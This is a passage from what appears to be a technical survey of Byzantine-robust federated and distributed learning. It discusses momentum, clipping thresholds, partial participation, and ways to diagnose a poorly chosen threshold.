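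Server momentum can still help a lot against noise. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) studies training with random noise added to protect participants' privacy. Switching off server momentum lowered accuracy by more than 30% in extreme cases, such as centered clipping on MNIST under two of the attacks.

### The bounds from 2026

Ruan and colleagues separate the error that momentum removes from the error that remains. Without worker momentum, the average squared gradient settles at a level of order

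κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²),

where κ is the robustness coefficient and G² and B² describe heterogeneity. With momentum, the σ² disappears and κG²/(1 − κB²) remains. They prove matching lower bounds for both cases. The rest of the error falls as 1/√T either way, so momentum lowers the final error without improving the rate of convergence.

For 16 workers, four of them Byzantine, the best possible κ is 0.5. When B is zero, momentum reduces the expression from 0.55σ² to 0.05σ² if G² is a tenth of σ², but only from 5.5σ² to 5σ² if G² is ten times σ².

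Gaucher and colleagues reach the same form by treating a robust rule as a source of slightly wrong gradients. If the true gradient is g, the squared error is at most κG² + κB²‖g‖², and only the second term shrinks as training converges. For a strongly convex loss with curvature at least μ, the excess loss is eventually at most κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)). The guarantee requires κB² to be below 1, and training becomes slower and less accurate as κB² approaches 1.

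The paper also introduces a rule related to centered clipping, with κ = 2f/(n − 3f). For 16 workers, κ is 0.15 with one Byzantine worker and 2 with four, so the guarantee tolerates any B² below 6.5 in the first case but only below 0.5 in the second. The paper's accelerated method needs far fewer rounds on badly conditioned losses but tolerates even less. When L/μ is 100, it tolerates κB² only up to about 0.1, ignoring constants.

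These results assume exact gradients, which let the server reach the best possible order of error without tracking which worker sent each gradient. With noisy gradients, the server needs that information, as the example with 400 workers showed. Both analyses describe a threshold that follows the changing spread among honest workers, so they don't cover centered clipping at a fixed τ, which has no finite κ.

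### When only some workers take part

Large systems often collect gradients from a random sample of workers in each round. If ten of 100 workers are Byzantine and each sample has ten workers, a sample contains one Byzantine worker on average. But it contains exactly one Byzantine worker in only 41% of rounds, none in 33%, and two or more in 26%.

In any one round, the probability that at least half the sample is Byzantine is about 0.07%. The chance of at least one such round is about 49% over 1,000 rounds and 99.9% over 10,000. No rule that uses only the current messages can be reliable in those rounds. The trimmed mean could return a vector of any length. A single clipping step at a fixed τ moves the estimate by at most τ, but that can still be a large error if τ is several times the honest spread.

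The simplest remedy is to sample more workers per round. With 20 workers per round, at least half are Byzantine only if the sample includes all ten attackers, which happens about once in 94 million rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) derives a sufficient condition on the sample size. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) object that this work requires participation rates too high to save much communication.

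Their own method keeps the latest momentum vector from every worker and aggregates all n vectors in every round, including those of workers not sampled in that round. The Byzantine fraction among the aggregated vectors is therefore always f/n, so a threshold based on that fraction need not change with the sample. In each round, the server multiplies every stored vector by 1 − αp, where p is the probability that a worker is sampled and α is the weight on a new gradient. Each sampled worker then adds α times its new gradient to its vector. In experiments with 20% Byzantine workers and 10% participation, this method had the best accuracy, while existing methods failed.

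The spread becomes wider, however, because some workers' latest gradients are newer than others'. Suppose all honest workers have the same constant gradient g plus noise of variance σ². From the update formula, the variance of a stored vector settles at

α(σ² + (1 − p)‖g‖²)/(2 − αp).

With α = p = 0.1, the variance of the stored vectors is 0.05σ² + 0.045‖g‖². Even without noise, their standard deviation is 21% of the gradient's length. A threshold measured when everyone takes part would not account for the second term, which is largest early in training.

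### Clipping changes in the gradient

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, limit the harm of a bad round without needing to know how many Byzantine workers are in it. The server keeps an estimate g of the gradient. In most rounds each sampled worker sends only how much its gradient has changed since the model's last step, computing the old and new gradients on the same examples. The server clips these changes at

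λ = 2L‖x_new − x_old‖,

passes them to a robust rule, and adds the result to g. L is the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient of the loss on any single example can change.

By the definition of L, an honest change has length at most L‖x_new − x_old‖. The threshold λ is twice this bound, so clipping never shortens an honest change unless workers compress their messages, which can lengthen them. Clipping also limits each Byzantine message to length λ. If the robust rule never returns a vector longer than its longest input, even a sample of only attackers can change g by at most λ. The correct change has length at most λ/2, so the error from that round is at most 1.5λ.

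The model's step is the learning rate γ times g, so this error is at most 3Lγ‖g‖, which shrinks as the gradient does. With a fixed threshold, the error can be as large at the end of training as at the start.

Each round only adds a change to g, so errors in g persist. With a small probability p, the server therefore starts afresh by asking a larger group for complete gradients. It does not clip these, so Byzantine workers must never exceed the assumed fraction δ̂ of this group. The group therefore needs at least f/δ̂ workers, which means the method still depends on an assumed maximum number of Byzantine workers, even though the formula for λ does not include their number. With ten Byzantine workers, the group needs 50 members if δ̂ = 0.2 and all 100 if δ̂ = 0.1.

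The theorem also counts a normal round as bad if more than a fraction δ̂ of the sample is Byzantine. In the example with ten sampled workers, this happens in 26% of rounds for δ̂ = 0.1, 6% for δ̂ = 0.2 and 0.07% for δ̂ = 0.4. Bad rounds lower the permitted learning rate. With p = 0.1, no compression and δ̂ = 0.1, the rate must stay below about 1/(172L). At that rate, a bad round causes an error of at most 1.7% of the length of g. Most of the restriction comes from the small p rather than the bad rounds, and a user must take small steps even if nobody attacks.

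The server also needs a value for L, which is hard to bound for a neural network. Honest workers need complete gradients, or very large batches, in the rounds that start afresh. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada consider this too inefficient for deep learning. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* restates the method and also analyses versions without complete gradients.

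Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on a classification problem with a simple convex loss. Five of the 20 workers were Byzantine, and the server sampled four workers per round, so attackers held a majority in about 3% of rounds. In those rounds, they pulled the model back towards its starting point. The model stayed near that point without clipping but converged to the exact solution with it. Every multiplier the researchers tried in place of 2L worked, although poor choices slowed convergence.

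For neural networks they propose a simpler version without fresh starts. The server subtracts its previous estimate from each message and clips the difference at λ‖x_new − x_old‖, where λ is now a tunable parameter. On MNIST, with five of 20 workers Byzantine, the aggregation rules did at least as well with clipping as without it, and no rule withstood the attack by temporary majorities without clipping. They leave a proof for momentum methods to future work.

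In the original method, both gradients come from the same examples, so most of the noise cancels when the model barely moves. In this version, the difference between a momentum vector and the server's estimate includes noise that does not vanish when the steps become short. Late in training, the threshold can therefore fall below the honest spread, and the server then clips nearly every message. It can still adjust its estimate, but only by a fraction λγ of the estimate's length per round, so if the first estimate were zero, the model would never move.

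### Sweeps of fixed thresholds

The two best-known tests of different thresholds reach different conclusions. In the test by Karimireddy and colleagues, thresholds of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 gave almost the same final accuracy, but no attack exploited the largest one. The threshold of 0.1 probably did well because the server starts each clipping step from its previous output. Even a threshold far too small for one round therefore lets the estimate follow the honest gradients over several rounds, much as momentum does. The test ran for 100 passes through the data, or about 7,800 rounds by the paper's settings, which is plenty of time for the estimate to catch up. It used no momentum, so it gives no evidence about how τ should change with β.

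Gorbunov and colleagues compared clipping thresholds of 1 and 10 in their system with validators and bans, with seven Byzantine workers out of 16. They chose the values by looking at normal training, so that a threshold of 10 clipped almost nothing and a threshold of 1 clipped almost half of the vectors. They repeated the clipping step until it converged, because stopping early could noticeably reduce the final accuracy.

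On CIFAR-10 without attackers, accuracy after 25,000 steps was 0.6% lower than with plain averaging for τ = 1, and 0.1% higher for τ = 10. The attacks made the difference much clearer:

| | τ = 1, strong clipping | τ = 10, weak clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors clipped in normal training | Almost half | Almost none |
| Accuracy without attack, compared with averaging | 0.6% lower | 0.1% higher |
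| Most harmful messages | Small and coordinated | Very large |

A larger threshold lets attackers who send large messages hold the output further from the honest value. If nine honest workers agree and seven attackers send very long vectors in one direction, repeated clipping settles at a distance of 7τ/9 from the honest value. The workers here clip each of 16 slices separately, so the distance is 0.78 per slice for τ = 1 and 7.8 for τ = 10. A threshold of 1 clipped nearly half of the honest slices, so their typical distance from the centre was probably about 1. With τ = 10, the attackers could therefore move a slice by nearly eight times that distance.

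Small coordinated messages do more damage under strong clipping because the rule then behaves like a median. Suppose each message is a single number, the honest ones have Gaussian noise, and all seven attackers send a value one standard deviation below the honest mean. The average of the 16 values moves down by 0.44 standard deviations, but their median moves down by nearly one. Lowering the threshold therefore protects against long messages but increases exposure to short ones.

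With τ = 1, one validator per step was enough against every attack except the small coordinated one, which required two. Gorbunov and colleagues recommend this combination, which uses an eighth of the computing power for checks. A project without validators cannot assume that τ = 1 would be enough. In these tests, bans usually removed all attackers within about 150 steps, so the results measure how well training recovers from a short attack. If an attack continued for the remaining 24,000 steps, small biases would accumulate for much longer.

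They repeated the comparison while training ALBERT-large, a language model, on text from Wikipedia, again with seven Byzantine workers out of 16. Without attackers, both thresholds gave a loss at most 1.3% higher than plain averaging. Training recovered from the attacks faster with strong clipping in this test. But they left out small coordinated messages, the kind of attack to which strong clipping was most vulnerable on CIFAR-10, because these were too difficult to produce efficiently across real machines.

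### Signs of a wrong threshold

The share of messages that the server clips is the easiest figure to record. If τ = ρ/√δ̂ and the assumptions about the spread hold, honest workers exceed the threshold at most a fraction δ̂ of the time. So if a run known to have no attackers clips 30% of messages at δ̂ = 0.05, either the spread was underestimated or the reference point is poor. A share near zero is less informative, because gradients with similar lengths never reach the formula's threshold and would not reach one a hundred times larger either.

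During an attack, the share of clipped messages can be misleadingly high or low. If 10% of the workers are Byzantine and send long messages, a correct threshold may clip nearly a fifth of all messages, half of them honest. Attackers who keep their messages just below the threshold leave the share unchanged. Adaptive Robust Clipping keeps the share nearly constant by design, so it can't be used to detect a wrong f̂.

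It helps to count each worker's clipped messages. If noise alone makes the server clip 5% of honest messages, an honest worker in a run without momentum should have about 50 messages clipped in 1,000 rounds, give or take 14. A worker with 200 clipped messages differs from the others in some lasting way, but the count cannot show whether it is malicious or has unusual data. With momentum, successive messages resemble each other, so honest counts vary more.

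An operator can detect a threshold that is too small by training once with clipping and once with plain averaging, both on machines known to be honest, and comparing the accuracy. This test doesn't measure protection against attacks, since an infinite threshold passes it perfectly. Overall accuracy can also stay high despite damage to a minority. If a class makes up 1% of the test data, the model can fail on it completely and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy for each class, or on each worker's data, better measures what clipping removes.

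Drift is the hardest sign to measure, but it is the closest to the actual harm. A server with clean data can compare its output with a trusted gradient in every round and average the differences. Averaging reduces the noise but leaves any lasting bias. For one parameter with a bias of 0.02σ and a trusted gradient with noise σ, the bias reaches twice the remaining noise only after 10,000 rounds. Larger trusted batches reduce the number of rounds needed. If the trusted data differ from the workers' data, the comparison will show a lasting difference even when every worker is honest.

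Without trusted data, the server can aggregate the same messages at two thresholds, such as τ and 2τ, and record the difference. If the difference keeps the same direction over many rounds, at least one output is biased. The cause may be long Byzantine messages or a long honest tail on one side. If all messages are shorter than τ, the two outputs are identical, so this comparison misses the small coordinated messages that momentum is meant to expose.

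A worker that passes all of these checks can still attack later in the run. In the experiments of Gorbunov and colleagues, the attackers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps, and in some tests for the first 10,000. The operator therefore has to keep recording the same figures until training ends. The operator also has to measure the spread again whenever the batch size or momentum changes.
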